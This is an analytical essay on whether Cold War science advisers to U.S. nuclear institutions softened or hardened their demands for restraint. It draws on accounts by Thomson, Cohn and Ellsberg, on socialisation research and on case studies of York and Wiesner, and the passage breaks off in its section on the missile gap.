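# What happens to safety advocates' positions once they join national security institutions

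## What were the advisers' posts, and how could a change of view be detected?

Many of the American scientists who built the first atomic bombs wanted governments to restrain the weapon afterwards. During the Cold War, some of these scientists and their successors argued for restraint in public, while others took posts in the bodies that designed nuclear weapons or advised the government on them. People still disagree about the effect of those posts. Some think the advisers gave up the demands they came in with and lent their names to an arms build-up. Others think they won limits that nobody could have won from outside. The question has returned since 2023, as researchers who worry about advanced artificial intelligence have joined government bodies that test AI models or begun to work with defence agencies.

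An insider has an appointed, employed or consulting role in a national security institution, usually with access to secret information. An outsider presses for restraint without such a role. Most of the scientists who count as insiders worked during the Cold War in or for one of five institutions, which differed a good deal in who picked the scientists and what they could do there.

### The five institutions

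The General Advisory Committee (GAC) advised the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian body that took over the wartime bomb project. Under the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, the President appointed its nine members "from civilian life" for six-year terms, with no Senate vote, and the members elected their own chairman. They first met in January 1947 and chose J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had run the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos. They met thirty times over the next five and a half years, and after each meeting Oppenheimer sent the commission a letter of advice, usually highly classified. They hired no analysts and relied on the commission for information. In the first year or two they often raised questions of their own, but later they mostly asked the commission what it wanted to know. Their remit was technical, though they also gave opinions on the need for weapons tests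 and on the aims of the hydrogen bomb programme. They could only advise, whereas Congress gave a parallel committee of War and Navy Department representatives the right to take an objection to the service secretaries, and through them to the President. Congress repealed the GAC's legal basis in August 1977, according to the U.S. Code's *42 USC 2036*.

The President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC) was closer to the president. President Eisenhower set it up in late 1957, weeks after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, and President Nixon abolished it in 1973. Presidents chose the members, mostly university and industrial scientists who served part time. They studied missiles, the space programme, a possible ban on nuclear tests, and non-military matters such as pesticides. No act of Congress protected the committee, so its members depended on each president's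 willingness to listen to them.

About twenty atomic physicists, most of them theorists, formed JASON in January 1960 to advise the government on nuclear matters, and the group's own managers have issued every invitation since, according to Finkbeiner's *JASON past, present, and future* (2011). The Institute for Defense Analyses, a research contractor, handled the group's administration until 1972, according to SNAC's *JASON Defense Advisory Group*, an archival directory entry. By 2011 JASON had 30 to 40 members, all with top-secret clearances, who spent six weeks each summer in La Jolla, California, answering technical questions from government agencies. They earned a daily fee ($850 in 2004) and kept out of policy. Half to three quarters of their studies were secret. Around 2001 DARPA, the Pentagon research agency that supplied nearly half of JASON's budget, told the group to admit three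 people of DARPA's choosing. The members refused and lost the contract, and a more senior Pentagon office then took them on. They still insisted on choosing their colleagues in December 2020, when the Federation of American Scientists' *JASON Abides* (2020) contrasted them with another Pentagon board to which the Trump administration had been appointing political allies. This rule keeps officials from packing the group, but members can still invite people who already think as they do.

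The weapons laboratories, chiefly Los Alamos in New Mexico and, from 1952, Livermore in California, designed the bombs and warheads. Congress had allowed the commission to do research through contractors, and the University of California ran both laboratories under contract. Most of their scientists were therefore university employees hired by laboratory managers, not presidential appointees. A laboratory physicist who came to oppose new weapons was opposing the work he was employed to do, whereas a part-time adviser who fell out with the government could go back to a professorship. The laboratories and the committees overlapped from the start, since at least six of the first nine GAC members had been closely associated with Los Alamos during the war.

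The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency was the only one of the five whose stated purpose was restraint. Congress created it in September 1961 to do research, prepare for and manage American participation in negotiations, inform the public, and plan systems for checking compliance with a treaty. Presidents appointed every director with the Senate's consent, as the U.S. State Department's *Directors of the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency* records. The U.S. Congress's *Public Law 87-297* (1961) also let the President name up to fifteen outside advisers, with the Senate's consent, who were to meet at least twice a year. The director advised the President and the Secretary of State, and had to take direction from the Secretary. The reference entry *Arms Control and Disarmament Act (1961) and Amendments* puts the usual staff at 200 to 300 people, too few for the work Congress had assigned,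 though it credits them with more leadership than their numbers would suggest. The agency closed in 1999.

### What a clearance allowed and forbade

Work on nuclear weapons in any of these places required a security clearance, which is official permission to see secret information. In the 1946 Act, Congress defined "restricted data" as all data on making or using atomic weapons, on producing fissionable material (the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction), and on using that material for power. The only exception was data that the commission had decided it could safely publish. Data in these categories was therefore secret by default, and this could include a physicist's own calculation that no official had seen.

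Before the commission employed anyone, the Federal Bureau of Investigation had to report on the candidate's "character, associations, and loyalty". Contractors had to promise in writing to keep restricted data from anyone who had not passed the same check. The check on associations let officials consider whom a scientist knew and which groups the scientist had joined, so someone active in a peace organisation might never be hired.

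A cleared adviser could read weapon designs and test results, sit in closed briefings, and argue with officials using the same facts. The adviser could not share those facts with anyone who lacked clearance. Disclosing them with reason to believe that it would injure the United States carried up to ten years in prison, and disclosing them with intent to injure the country carried up to life, or death if a jury recommended it. The Act did not forbid opinions, so an adviser could say in public that a new bomb was unnecessary, but he had to leave out any reasons that relied on secret data. An official could then tell the public that the adviser was wrong for reasons that were also secret.

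Clearances also make the historian's work harder. An adviser might argue strongly for restraint in a classified letter but say nothing in print, and for decades anyone relying on the published record would have thought that adviser compliant.

### Disarmament and arms control

Critics most often allege that advisers moved from supporting disarmament to supporting arms control. Disarmament means getting rid of weapons and the means to make them. Arms control leaves the arsenals in place but limits them in ways meant to make war less likely. Its central idea is strategic stability, a condition in which neither nuclear power has reason to strike first, even in a crisis.

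The two aims can lead to opposite decisions. A disarmer opposes a proposal to put nuclear missiles on submarines because it adds weapons. An arms controller may welcome it because an enemy cannot easily find and destroy submarines, so their owner has less reason to fire early in a crisis for fear of losing everything. Missile defence divides people less predictably. Its appeal is that it destroys weapons instead of cities, but an arms controller may fear that a country with good defences will be tempted to strike first, or that its rival will build more missiles to get through.

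Wilson (2014), in a history of American arms control experts, traces arms control to the years before 1960, when local communities of disarmament advocates mixed with theorists of nuclear deterrence (the policy of preventing attack by threatening retaliation). On his account, the early field had no settled doctrine, and people interpreted "stability" in several ways. A scientist who took up arms control in those years might therefore have been persuaded in a seminar with no officials present, rather than by adopting a government doctrine.

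The labels "arms control" and "disarmament" also cause trouble, because their meanings overlap. American law gives them a single definition, which covers everything from the inspection and limitation of armaments to their elimination (*22 U.S.C. §§ 2561 to 2566*). Historians' usage varies too. *Containing science*, a study of scientists' challenge to nuclear weapons, counts Hans Bethe, George Kistiakowsky and Jerome Wiesner among the scientists who pushed for disarmament, and describes them as working within government "to restrain the arms race", a phrase that would suit arms controllers equally well. A person can also want both, with a test ban now as a step towards abolition later. A list of what a scientist asked for before and after is therefore much better evidence of a change of view than a switch from writing "disarmament" to writing "arms control", which is weak evidence.

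### Softening, hardening and co-optation

A person's position softens when their demands for restraint become weaker or narrower, and hardens when those demands become stronger or broader. Hardening does not mean becoming more hawkish. A scientist who goes from demanding the abolition of nuclear weapons to demanding a limit on tests has softened.

Either change can occur in what a person believes without occurring in what they say, or the reverse. Government policy is a separate matter. An adviser might still think all nuclear weapons should go, argue in a memo for a limit on tests because nothing larger has a chance, and then watch the government build more missiles. In that case, her belief has not changed, her stated position has softened, and policy has gone against her. James Thomson's "effectiveness trap", staying silent now to keep influence for later, is also a change in speech that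 may leave belief unchanged.

Committee papers make the first two hard to tell apart. The GAC sought unanimity and reached it with very few exceptions, so one of its letters shows what up to nine people were willing to endorse, which may be less than some of them wanted. A JASON study that covers only physics cannot show whether its members' positions softened. *Containing science* concludes that the scientists' dissent met "consistent defeat", but even if that is right, it does not show whether they changed their minds.

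Co-optation is a claim about institutions. The term comes from the sociologist Philip Selznick, whose *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949) examined the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency that produced electricity and promised to work through local people. Selznick defined it as an organisation taking new people into its leadership or policy-making to ward off a threat. *Dusty Books?* (Hinings, Greenwood and Meyer, 2018) highlights a distinction in Selznick's book that later users of the term tend to drop. Formal co-optation gives people titles, public standing and administrative work "without an actual transfer of power". Informal co-optation gives them real power, and stays informal because the organisation would find it awkward to admit how much it has yielded. At the Tennessee Valley Authority, informal co-optation gave outside interests real power, which led the agency to drift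 from its original goals.

On paper the GAC looks like the formal kind, since its members had a title, a statutory right to be consulted and no power to stop anything. But if the commissioners usually followed its advice, they were sharing power with it in practice. Finding out whether they did requires looking at particular decisions.

Selznick's newcomers changed the agency, which is nearly the opposite of what people now mean by co-optation. Holdo and Bengtsson's *Non-Cooptation as Strategy* gives the current meaning as absorbing opponents "without giving them any new advantages", after which they no longer look independent and lose their standing. The charge against the science advisers is that they were co-opted in this second sense, absorbed by an institution in a way that protected it from the change they sought. This can happen even if the critics keep all their beliefs, because a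 critic who spends the year in closed meetings is not speaking for the public campaign.

### Selection and socialisation

If insiders do turn out to hold milder views than outsiders, selection or socialisation could explain the difference. Selection means that members think alike because of who joins, who is admitted and who leaves, while socialisation means that they come to think alike because membership changes them.

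An invented example shows how easily departures can be mistaken for changes of view. Ten advocates of restraint join a weapons agency. On a scale from 0 (no restraint) to 10 (abolition), three of them score 9 and seven score 5, for an average of 6.2. A year later the three leave in protest. The average among those who remain is 5.0, and a visitor would conclude that the agency had softened its critics, though nobody changed their mind. The average would also be 5.0 if all ten had stayed and each had come down by 1.2 points. The average can even fall when views harden. If the three leave and the other seven each move up from 5 to 6, it drops from 6.2 to 6.0.

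Selection at entry has the same effect. If ten more advocates, all scoring 9, failed the check on their associations or never received an invitation, insiders and outsiders would already differ by 2.8 points on the first day, before the agency could have influenced anyone.

A change of view could be detected by following individuals instead of averages, comparing dated statements of what each person asked for in the year before the appointment and in the years after. But some advisers have almost no record from before they entered weapons work. According to the Physics History Network's *Herbert F. York*, the physicist was born in November 1921 and joined Berkeley's Radiation Laboratory, then part of the bomb project, in 1943. He went on to direct Livermore, sit on PSAC twice, run research at the Pentagon and advise the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. York had barely been an adult before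 he joined the laboratory, so there is almost nothing to compare his later views with.

Private papers can help show where advisers' stated views differed from their beliefs. Wilson used the letters and papers of many experts as well as their publications and government records. A diary entry or a letter to a spouse can show that a cautious memo was tactical. But private papers are imperfect evidence of belief, because people write differently to a general than to a friend in the peace movement, and someone writing a memoir thirty years later has a reputation to protect. Papers written at the time deserve more weight, especially where they embarrass the writer.

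Comparing advisers with peers who stayed outside also helps avoid attributing changes to membership when events caused them. Many Americans, for example, changed their views about weapons after the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949. If outsiders' views shifted as much as insiders' did, the news probably changed both, and membership explains little. The two groups must have started with similar views, which has to be checked against the dated statements. The peers must also have really been outside, which is hard to ensure because some of Wilson's experts criticised defence policy before Congress and joined residents in protest against missile defence sites while still using their White House contacts.

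Even with all of this evidence, historians cannot know what the same scientist would have argued after turning the post down. Scientists did not end up in these posts at random. Those who accepted probably trusted the government more than those who refused, or were more ambitious, or had already begun to change their minds, and any of these could explain a later difference in their views. The closest substitute would be to compare two scientists with matching records, one of whom declined for a reason unrelated to politics, such as a sick relative, but such pairs are rare. A finding that service softened or hardened a particular adviser's views can therefore be probable at best. Findings about advisers' effect on policy are weaker still, because historians can compare one adviser with another but have no arms race without American science advisers to compare with the real one.

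## How can membership change what a person argues?

Checkel's *International Institutions and Socialization in Europe* (2005) describes three ways an institution can get its members to conform. They may calculate that agreeing benefits them, they may play the role they think the job requires, or colleagues may convince them. A member's memos and diary will probably express different views if the member has only calculated that agreeing is beneficial, but will express the same view if colleagues have convinced them.

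The fullest first-hand accounts come from officials who worked on the Vietnam War and from researchers who lived among nuclear strategists and weapons designers. These accounts are good evidence that these processes happen, but poor evidence of how often they happened to science advisers.

### Staying quiet to stay effective

James Thomson worked on East Asian policy from 1961 to 1966, first at the State Department and then on the National Security Council staff. After he left to teach history at Harvard, he asked in *How Could Vietnam Happen?* (Thomson, 1968) why the many officials who doubted the war had done so little to stop it.

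Much of Thomson's answer concerned what officials called "effectiveness", a mixture of training, style and connections that made superiors willing to listen. The worst thing a colleague could whisper about an official was that he was beginning to lose his effectiveness. Officials believed that every objection used some of it up, so they let one issue pass in order to be heard on the next. Thomson called this a trap, because an adviser who keeps quiet to save his influence for a later issue will have the same reason to keep quiet when that issue arrives.

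Thomson saw rich and famous men, whose place in history was already secure, say nothing because they feared losing their connection with power, so money does not explain this silence very well. He also thought American officials had more reason to stay than British-style ministers, who can resign and keep arguing from a seat in parliament.

Some doubters did speak, and Thomson called what happened to them the "domestication of dissenters". When George Ball, the Under Secretary of State, began to express doubts about Vietnam, his colleagues warmly encouraged him to become the in-house devil's advocate. At each stage they asked for his objections and then escalated the war. Thomson supposed that Ball could feel he had fought for the right side, and that the others could feel they had given the case against the war a full hearing. Thomson admitted that this kind of treatment had worked on him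 too, since he felt dignity and acceptance when his White House superior called him his "favorite dove".

The White House also co-opted its doubters by putting them to work on public relations, because they seemed best able to soothe doubters outside government. A colleague of Thomson's who had dealt with Indochina since 1954 spent three quarters of his working days answering important critics, softening presidential speeches and meeting delegations of Quakers, clergymen and academics. The doubters were told to keep such people away from busy policymakers. Thomson had to prepare a pamphlet called *Why Vietnam*, and he fought unsuccessfully to put a question mark after the title.

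Thomson thought other pressures did change what officials believed. Officials who took part in a decision acquired a stake in it, which grew with each later decision until changing their minds would have meant repudiating everything they had done. Exhaustion also narrowed their thinking. Thomson repeated an old story about Henry Stimson, the former Secretary of War, whose method for achieving peace was to bring a few able men who believed it was possible to Washington, work them until they no longer believed it, and then replace them with new ones. Part-time science advisers were less exposed to exhaustion, but those who had recommended a weapon still had a stake in it.

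If the effectiveness trap was restraining a science adviser, he should object much more strongly in letters to friends than in official memos, and speak more freely after leaving. A domesticated dissenter objects often and strongly in official settings, where everyone listens politely and then decides against him. Someone who simply lost the argument would leave the same record, so it helps to know whether officials ever changed a plan because of his objections. Thomson allowed that the war might have escalated faster if Ball had kept silent or left before he did, in the autumn of 1966.

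### Leaving or speaking up

The economist Albert Hirschman described the general version of this problem in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Members who dislike what an organisation is doing can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. Complaints carry more weight when the complainer might leave. But the members who care most are often the first to go, so the organisation loses the people who would have complained most effectively.

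Discussing Thomson's account of Vietnam, Hirschman thought that an official dissenter lost much of his influence. Colleagues knew in advance what he would say and could discount it, and by joining the team he had given up his strongest means of pressure, the threat to resign in protest. Hirschman also noticed that the worse an organisation's conduct becomes, the more its critics feel they must stay to prevent something worse. An adviser who thinks this way will find it harder to resign as his reasons for resigning grow stronger.

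Insiders can reply that leaving forfeits influence too. Thomson put their case fairly: by staying, one may prevent a few bad things and perhaps bring about a few good ones, and "to exit is to lose even those marginal chances". An adviser on nuclear weapons who leaves also loses access to new secret data, so his arguments go out of date. If he leaves quietly, as officials usually prefer, he gains no outside influence to replace what he lost.

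Which side of this argument is right depends on whether officials would mind losing the adviser and whether they ever change a decision because of him. The part-time scientists had less to lose than Ball by threatening to leave, because they had university posts. But a president who did not mind losing a physicist could usually find another.

### Learning the experts' language

Carol Cohn's first-hand account, *Sex and Death in the Rational World of Defense Intellectuals* (1987), is the best evidence that an institution can change how a critic thinks, as well as what she says. In the summer of 1984, Cohn was one of 48 college teachers who attended a two-week workshop on nuclear weapons and arms control. It was taught by "defence intellectuals", civilians who moved between government, universities and research institutes and worked out the theory behind American nuclear strategy. Their calm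 in discussing nuclear war appalled her, but she liked many of them, and she stayed for a year at their university centre to find out how they could think that way.

She began by learning the acronyms, and found them fun. Submarine-launched cruise missiles, for instance, were called "slick'ems". Nearly everyone she watched, hawks and doves alike, enjoyed using such words, partly for the thrill of belonging to a small group who understood them. As she became fluent, she grew less afraid of nuclear war.

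She then tried asking her questions in ordinary English, to see whether a well-informed person could hold a conversation without the jargon. The men treated her as ignorant or simple-minded, and she soon gave up. Once she used terms like "escalation dominance" and "preemptive strikes", they gave her long and serious answers, but she could no longer say what she had come to say. The experts' nearest term for peace was "strategic stability", and anyone who said "peace" sounded like a soft-headed activist.

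A passage that Cohn quotes shows how the experts reasoned. A columnist supposes that each missile carries a single warhead and that an attacker needs about two warheads to destroy one enemy missile in its silo. He concludes that the aggressor "ends up worse off than the aggressed". The arithmetic is correct. If each side has 1,000 missiles and one side fires them all, it destroys 500 and has none left, while its victim still has 500. But 1,000 nuclear warheads have also exploded in the victim's country. Cohn understood the conclusion only when she realised that he was counting weapons, not people.

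Her own thinking changed within weeks. She found that she could discuss nuclear weapons for days without once thinking of the people the weapons would burn. She became excited about a new military justification for promising never to use nuclear weapons first, and a day or two later was horrified that she had needed one. Sometimes she struggled to work out what two rival proposals had in common, such as the aim of managing the arms race instead of ending it, and then realised she had known this before she arrived. In her summary, the choice had become "good nukes" or "bad nukes" instead of nukes or no nukes. Someone could move from supporting disarmament to supporting arms control in this way without deciding to.

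Cohn had no secret clearance or government job, and she was watching herself for this effect, so neither secrecy nor official pressure is needed to explain it. But she is one person, and the effect was evidently not permanent, since within about three years she had noticed the change and published a fierce criticism of it. She also said that being inside had given her questions she could not otherwise have had, including who was actually responsible for the endless modernisation of nuclear weapons.

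If membership had changed how a science adviser thought, he would use the technical vocabulary in his private letters as well as his memos, and his objections would shift from whether to have a weapon to where to put it. A scientist who used the vocabulary only in front of generals was more likely expressing his existing views in their terms.

### Why moral arguments dropped out

Officials refused to count moral objections as science, which gave scientists another reason to drop them. Rubinson (2016) argues in *Redefining Science* that the U.S. government came to treat science as a strictly technical activity that served national security, and dismissed scientists who opposed nuclear weapons on moral grounds as "emotional". Many scientists responded by limiting themselves to technical arguments for arms control.

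Relying on technical arguments made scientists easier to answer. *Containing science*, Rubinson's dissertation, describes how the government responded to scientists who gave technical reasons against a weapon by promoting other scientists who gave equally technical reasons for it. A member of Congress who could not follow the physics would see only that the experts disagreed. Technical objections can also be overtaken by new technology. A physicist who says that a missile defence will not work has no argument left once somebody builds one that does, unless he has also kept his other objections clear.

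Anyone who wanted to be heard as a scientist felt this pressure, not only insiders. Rubinson thinks that scientists' picture of themselves as objective, apolitical experts made it worse. Comparing insiders with outside scientists would therefore miss much of the effect, because both groups had softened what they said. The better comparison is with people who were not scientists. Rubinson writes that when protest against nuclear weapons revived in the 1980s, grassroots activists took up the moral arguments that most scientists had abandoned.

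Scientists who had only adapted to the rule would have kept their moral reasons in private and perhaps returned to them in retirement. If those reasons also disappeared from their private papers, the scientists had done more than adapt.

### Secrets and the people who lack them

In late 1968, Henry Kissinger, who was about to enter the White House, asked Daniel Ellsberg for advice on Vietnam. Ellsberg had worked on the war for the Pentagon and for RAND, a research institute with many defence contracts. He also warned Kissinger about the special clearances he would soon receive. Mother Jones' *Daniel Ellsberg on the Limits of Knowledge* (2010) reprints the warning from Ellsberg's memoir.

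Ellsberg predicted that Kissinger would first be thrilled by the secret information. Then, for about two weeks, he would feel like a fool for having written about these subjects for years without it. After that he would forget ever having lacked it and would think everyone else a fool. He would take two or three years to learn that secret information is often wrong and can mislead him as badly as a newspaper can.

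Ellsberg said that Kissinger would eventually find it very hard to learn from anyone without his security clearances. Whenever such a person offered advice, Kissinger would wonder whether they would say the same thing if they knew what he knew. Ellsberg said people found this so tiring that they stopped listening, as he had seen his superiors, his colleagues and himself do. Since Kissinger would also have to lie to people without clearances about what he knew, he would end up thinking mainly about what he wanted them to believe.

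If an adviser who once belonged to a movement for restraint stopped listening to people without clearances, he would be cut off from those most likely to hold him to his old demands. But this need not push him towards supporting weapons, because he would also stop listening to uncleared hawks, including newspaper columnists and most members of Congress. Which way he moves depends on who else has clearances, and in the Cold War these were mostly people whose job was to build, buy or plan for weapons.

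Ellsberg may not have remembered the conversation accurately. He published his account more than thirty years later, after becoming famous as an opponent of secrecy, and *Who Will Tell the People?*, The Nation's review of the memoir, calls his understanding of his relations with other people "at least open to question". But the warning he recalls giving includes an unflattering admission about himself, which makes his account more credible.

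Secrecy also keeps doubters from arguing in public, only partly because of criminal penalties. *Secrecy, Whistleblowing*, an essay on Ellsberg's website, describes insiders who know that officials are hiding facts from Congress and the public rather than from an enemy, but who say nothing because they have come to feel bound by their promise to keep secrets. In an interview at the National Security Archive, a former insider says that people with clearances have often spent a lifetime proving they can be trusted with secrets, and that this trust becomes part of their identity.

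Some former officials valued their clearances long after leaving office. In July 1971, weeks after Ellsberg leaked thousands of secret pages to the press, the Harvard economist Francis Bator, a former White House aide, wrote to Kissinger to plead that "the right set of outsiders", himself included, should keep their access. A 1971 memo in the CIA's online reading room is about the letter. A government's power to withdraw something people want this much gives it leverage over them, even if it never uses that power.

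If secrecy itself influences an adviser, he will probably begin to take outsiders less seriously soon after he receives his clearance, and answer their arguments by saying that they don't have the facts. He may start listening again once he loses the clearance. If he changed his mind because of what he read, he should be able to say which facts convinced him when the documents become public decades later.

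### Pay, and life in a laboratory

Consulting fees could soften a critic even if nobody threatened to withdraw them, because the consultant knows who renews the contract and can guess what would annoy that person. Wilson has documented the consulting income of Cold War arms control experts, but the income alone does not show that it changed what anyone argued. Six five-day weeks at JASON's 2004 daily fee would have paid about $25,500, which a professor with a secure salary could have done without, whereas a weapons designer at Livermore who resigned in protest gave up his whole salary.

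In *Several Roads Lead to International Norms, but Few Via International Socialization* (2005), political scientist Liesbet Hooghe argues that people who act from self-interest will change their preferences when the incentives change, while people who have absorbed an institution's values will not. By this test, a consultant who became much more critical in the year his contracts ended would look self-interested, unless the contracts ended because he had become critical. Dated statements can sometimes show which came first.

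The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson had campaigned for a freeze on nuclear arsenals before he moved to Livermore in the late 1980s to study its weapons scientists. His book *Nuclear Rites* (1996) describes people of varied politics, including liberals who had opposed the Vietnam War. Many had no strong views about nuclear strategy when they arrived, and had come for interesting physics and good equipment or because they preferred the laboratory to university life.

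According to Gusterson, the weapons scientists came to share the belief that they designed nuclear weapons so that nobody would use them. They learned this belief gradually, along with the habits of their workplace. New scientists waited for their clearances, learned what they could not tell their families, and over the years took on more responsibility for nuclear tests in Nevada. Gusterson interpreted the tests as rites of passage. Each success strengthened the designers' feeling that human beings could control these weapons, and this supported their confidence that deterrence would keep working. A treaty banning tests would have ended the experience on which that confidence depended.

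Most of the scientists Gusterson studied had not called for restraint before they joined the laboratory, and people who thought the work was wrong presumably did not apply. His book is therefore better evidence of how working at a laboratory forms convictions than of how it weakens them. It also suggests that a young physicist who arrived with mild doubts would change views gradually over years, that the change would be tied to the work itself, and that the physicist would express the same views to every audience.

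### How inside knowledge can harden a critic

The same access that made insiders dismiss outsiders could also turn them against official policy. An outsider who doubts an official claim has to allow that secret evidence may support it, but an insider can check that evidence. If it is poor, officials can no longer tell him that he would agree if he knew what they knew. He also gains credibility with the public for having seen the documents, even if he cannot describe them.

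By Ellsberg's account in *Secrecy & Whistleblowing*, he had lived by the insider's code of secrecy for a decade. In his safe at RAND he had 7,000 pages that he believed showed four presidents and their administrations had lied for 23 years about what they were planning and doing in Vietnam. He decided to stop helping to conceal this and to release the pages, which became known as the Pentagon Papers.

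His own case does not fully fit his warning, because he learned from people who had no clearances. The Nation's reviewer includes young men who went to prison for refusing the draft among the influences that moved him. His rough timetable may still be right. If new insiders are dazzled at first and take two or three years to see the limits of secret information, someone who serves for a few months may leave more deferential than someone who stays for ten years. Several science advisers who came to oppose weapons they had once supported, such as Herbert York, had been inside for far longer than a few months.

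If an adviser began to demand more because of what he learned, the change should follow a particular briefing, study or test, and he should be able to name a specific official claim he found to be wrong. If his demands grew only after he lost his post, resentment explains the change at least as well.

### Tests from other institutions

First-hand accounts cannot show how much of the difference between insiders and outsiders comes from membership and how much from who joined. Researchers have tried to separate the two in other institutions, most carefully among officials of the European Commission, the European Union's executive body.

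Commission officials are supposed to put Europe's interest above their own country's, and they favour deciding policy at the European level more than other people do. Across thirteen policy areas, Hooghe found that average support for this was 65 percent among top officials, 56 percent among national elites and 53 percent among the public. An observer could easily conclude that working at the Commission had changed the officials' views.

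Hooghe surveyed senior officials around 1996 and again around 2002, and pooled the 198 responses to test whether officials who had served longer were more in favour of European government, after allowing for their country, party, earlier career and national interest. Each extra year of service was associated with a rise of 0.014 points on a seven-point scale, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At that rate an official would take 71 years to move one point, or about 24 years at the top of the margin of error. Coming from a federal country such as Germany or Belgium mattered much more than length of service, as did earlier work in a national civil service.

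Among the 78 officials who had joined before they were thirty, however, support rose by 0.077 points a year, or one point in about thirteen years. Hooghe notes that psychologists would expect this, because new experiences affect people more when they have few earlier ones to compare them with. She also found little sign of the obvious kinds of selection. Only about a quarter of the officials she interviewed said they had joined out of European idealism, while 39 percent mentioned building a career.

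She compared people who had served for different lengths of time, and they may already have differed when they joined, a problem she could not fully remove. Murdoch, Kassim and colleagues (2018), in *Do International Institutions Matter?*, followed the same people over time instead. They matched respondents across two anonymous surveys of Commission staff, from 2008 and 2014, by age, sex, nationality, education, department and year of entry, which gave them 165 people.

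On a five-point scale, average support for European government rose by 0.161 in departments that the Commission had left alone and fell by 0.163 in those it had reorganised. The difference of 0.324 is about a third of the usual spread in how much individuals changed, and is unlikely to be due to chance. Murdoch and colleagues conclude that the Commission shapes its officials' values and that upheaval interrupts the process. Resentment of the reorganisation could also explain the fall in support. The rise in the undisturbed departments is more direct evidence of socialisation, but it was too small to rule out chance by the usual standard. Connolly and Kassim (2016), in *'Supranationalism' in Question*, also reached a mixed answer, finding that both earlier careers and experience inside the Commission played a part.

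Military service gives cleaner evidence because governments have sometimes assigned it regardless of people's opinions. Argentina drafted young men by lottery. Ertola Navajas, Lopez Villalba and colleagues (2022) used survey answers from 1,133 men born between 1958 and 1976 to compare those the lottery had made liable for service with those it had spared. Years later, the conscripts were more likely to think that violence could be a justified way to settle conflicts, that military service should be compulsory, and that coups could deserve support. Because the lottery decided who served, selection cannot explain the difference. Service lasted only one to two years, according to the study's public registration, *Military Conscription and Beliefs* (Lopez, 2018).

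*The Political Legacies of Combat* (Grossman, Manekin and Miodownik, 2015) estimates how combat affects Israeli soldiers' political views, using the health rankings that determine who may serve in combat. Former combatants were less willing to negotiate and compromise with the Palestinians, and more likely to vote for hawkish parties. The comparison is sound only if the health differences did not affect politics in some other way. openDemocracy's *In Israel, intense combat spurs peace activism* accepts the general finding but points out that intense combat has turned some soldiers into activists against the occupation.

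These studies show that institutions can change political beliefs, at least in the young and when service takes over their whole lives. The Argentine conscripts were about eighteen, had to serve, and lived under military discipline. A fifty-year-old professor who flew to Washington for two days a month was more like the Commission's officials, although they worked full time. Hooghe's results suggest that the professor's beliefs would have changed slowly, if at all. A physicist who went to Livermore straight from graduate school was more like the officials who joined the Commission before thirty.

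None of the researchers studied secrecy or asked about demands for restraint. Their surveys also measured what people were willing to tell a researcher in confidence. Thomson's officials would probably have admitted their doubts about Vietnam in such a survey and then kept quiet in the next meeting, so Hooghe's small numbers are no evidence against the effectiveness trap. The senior part-time advisers are more likely to have softened what they said than what they believed. The young full-time laboratory staff are the most likely to have changed their beliefs.

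## Did service inside change what the advisers believed?

Herbert York joined the wartime bomb project at about 21, became Livermore's first director in 1952, and ran the Pentagon's research from the end of 1958. He was young and employed full time, so these institutions should have been able to shape his beliefs, but he spent much of the rest of his life arguing that better weapons were making the country less safe.

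York is one of five prominent scientists whose views can be dated fairly well. The others are George Kistiakowsky, the chemist who designed the explosive trigger of the atomic bomb; Jerome Wiesner, an MIT engineer who became President Kennedy's science adviser; and the physicists Hans Bethe and Edward Teller, who disagreed for decades about the hydrogen bomb. York, Kistiakowsky and Wiesner came to favour restraint after years of building or promoting weapons. Bethe went back and forth, at least in what he worked on, and Teller's views hardly changed.

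### How York turned against the arms race

York's first reaction to Hiroshima was elation, according to an archive's summary of a filmed interview, GBH's *Interview with Herbert York, 1988* (1988). As a student at Berkeley after the war, he heard Oppenheimer speak to huge crowds about the bomb, but his boss, Ernest Lawrence, told him to concentrate on his work. In *Lecture by Herbert Frank York, October 12, 2005* (2005), York recalled that he obeyed and joined none of the scientists' groups trying to do something about the arms race. At Livermore, he and his colleagues believed that great breakthroughs in weapons remained to be discovered.

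GBH describes two turning points for York. After Sputnik, Eisenhower decided that arms control talks had to accompany military preparations, and York, who was joining PSAC at about that time, came to agree. Then, at the Pentagon, he gradually concluded that technology would never solve the country's defence problem. Twenty years after Livermore opened, he no longer believed in the breakthroughs. In an interview from about 2004 for the UNLV Nevada Test Site Oral History Project, he said that work on a nuclear-powered rocket had taught him about the problems that later made him unenthusiastic about a nuclear-powered aeroplane.

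York left the Pentagon in 1961, after a heart attack and a change of president, but he did not take his case to the public until the end of the decade. In about 1969 he spoke about the nuclear arms race at a ceremony for Harold Brown, the new president of Caltech. As he walked out, a woman told him, "That speech was written in Moscow." He expanded the speech into a book, *Race to Oblivion* (1970). *Herbert York (1921-2009)* (Magraw, 2009) quotes the book's warning that seeking purely technical solutions would steadily worsen the country's position. By then York was also speaking against missile defence and against missiles carrying several separately aimed warheads.

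York later softened his position on a complete ban on nuclear tests. When Brown, as Secretary of Defense in the late 1970s, asked him about a ban, York replied in a letter that the country would be safe without tests, but that a ban would be unstable because the American national security establishment would never stop worrying about what the Russians were doing. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency knew about the letter and was unhappy when President Carter appointed York to negotiate such a ban. York looked into allowing perhaps three tests a year instead, but found that nobody wanted a quota. He also changed his mind about the hydrogen bomb. In a 1976 book, he had defended the scientists who advised against it in 1949. By about 2004, he thought the United States should have tried to avoid building it but would have failed, because a Soviet bomb that came first would have caused an even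 more frantic arms race.

York had lost confidence in American politics, but he had not gone back to believing that the country needed better bombs. In *Interview with Herbert Frank York, July 18, 2004* (York, 2004), he still argued that testing was not essential. He pointed out that every country's first bomb had worked, and that people with no experience of designing bombs had built all of them.

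### The missile gap

Wiesner's change of view began with a false alarm. In 1957 he served on the Gaither panel, a group of outside experts Eisenhower had asked to study how the country could protect itself from nuclear attack. The Soviet Union had just tested its first intercontinental missile, and the CIA told the panel that the Soviets could have several hundred by the early 1960s if they wanted to. The United States had no programme on that scale. In November, a month after Sputnik, the panel called for more missiles and a large shelter programme.

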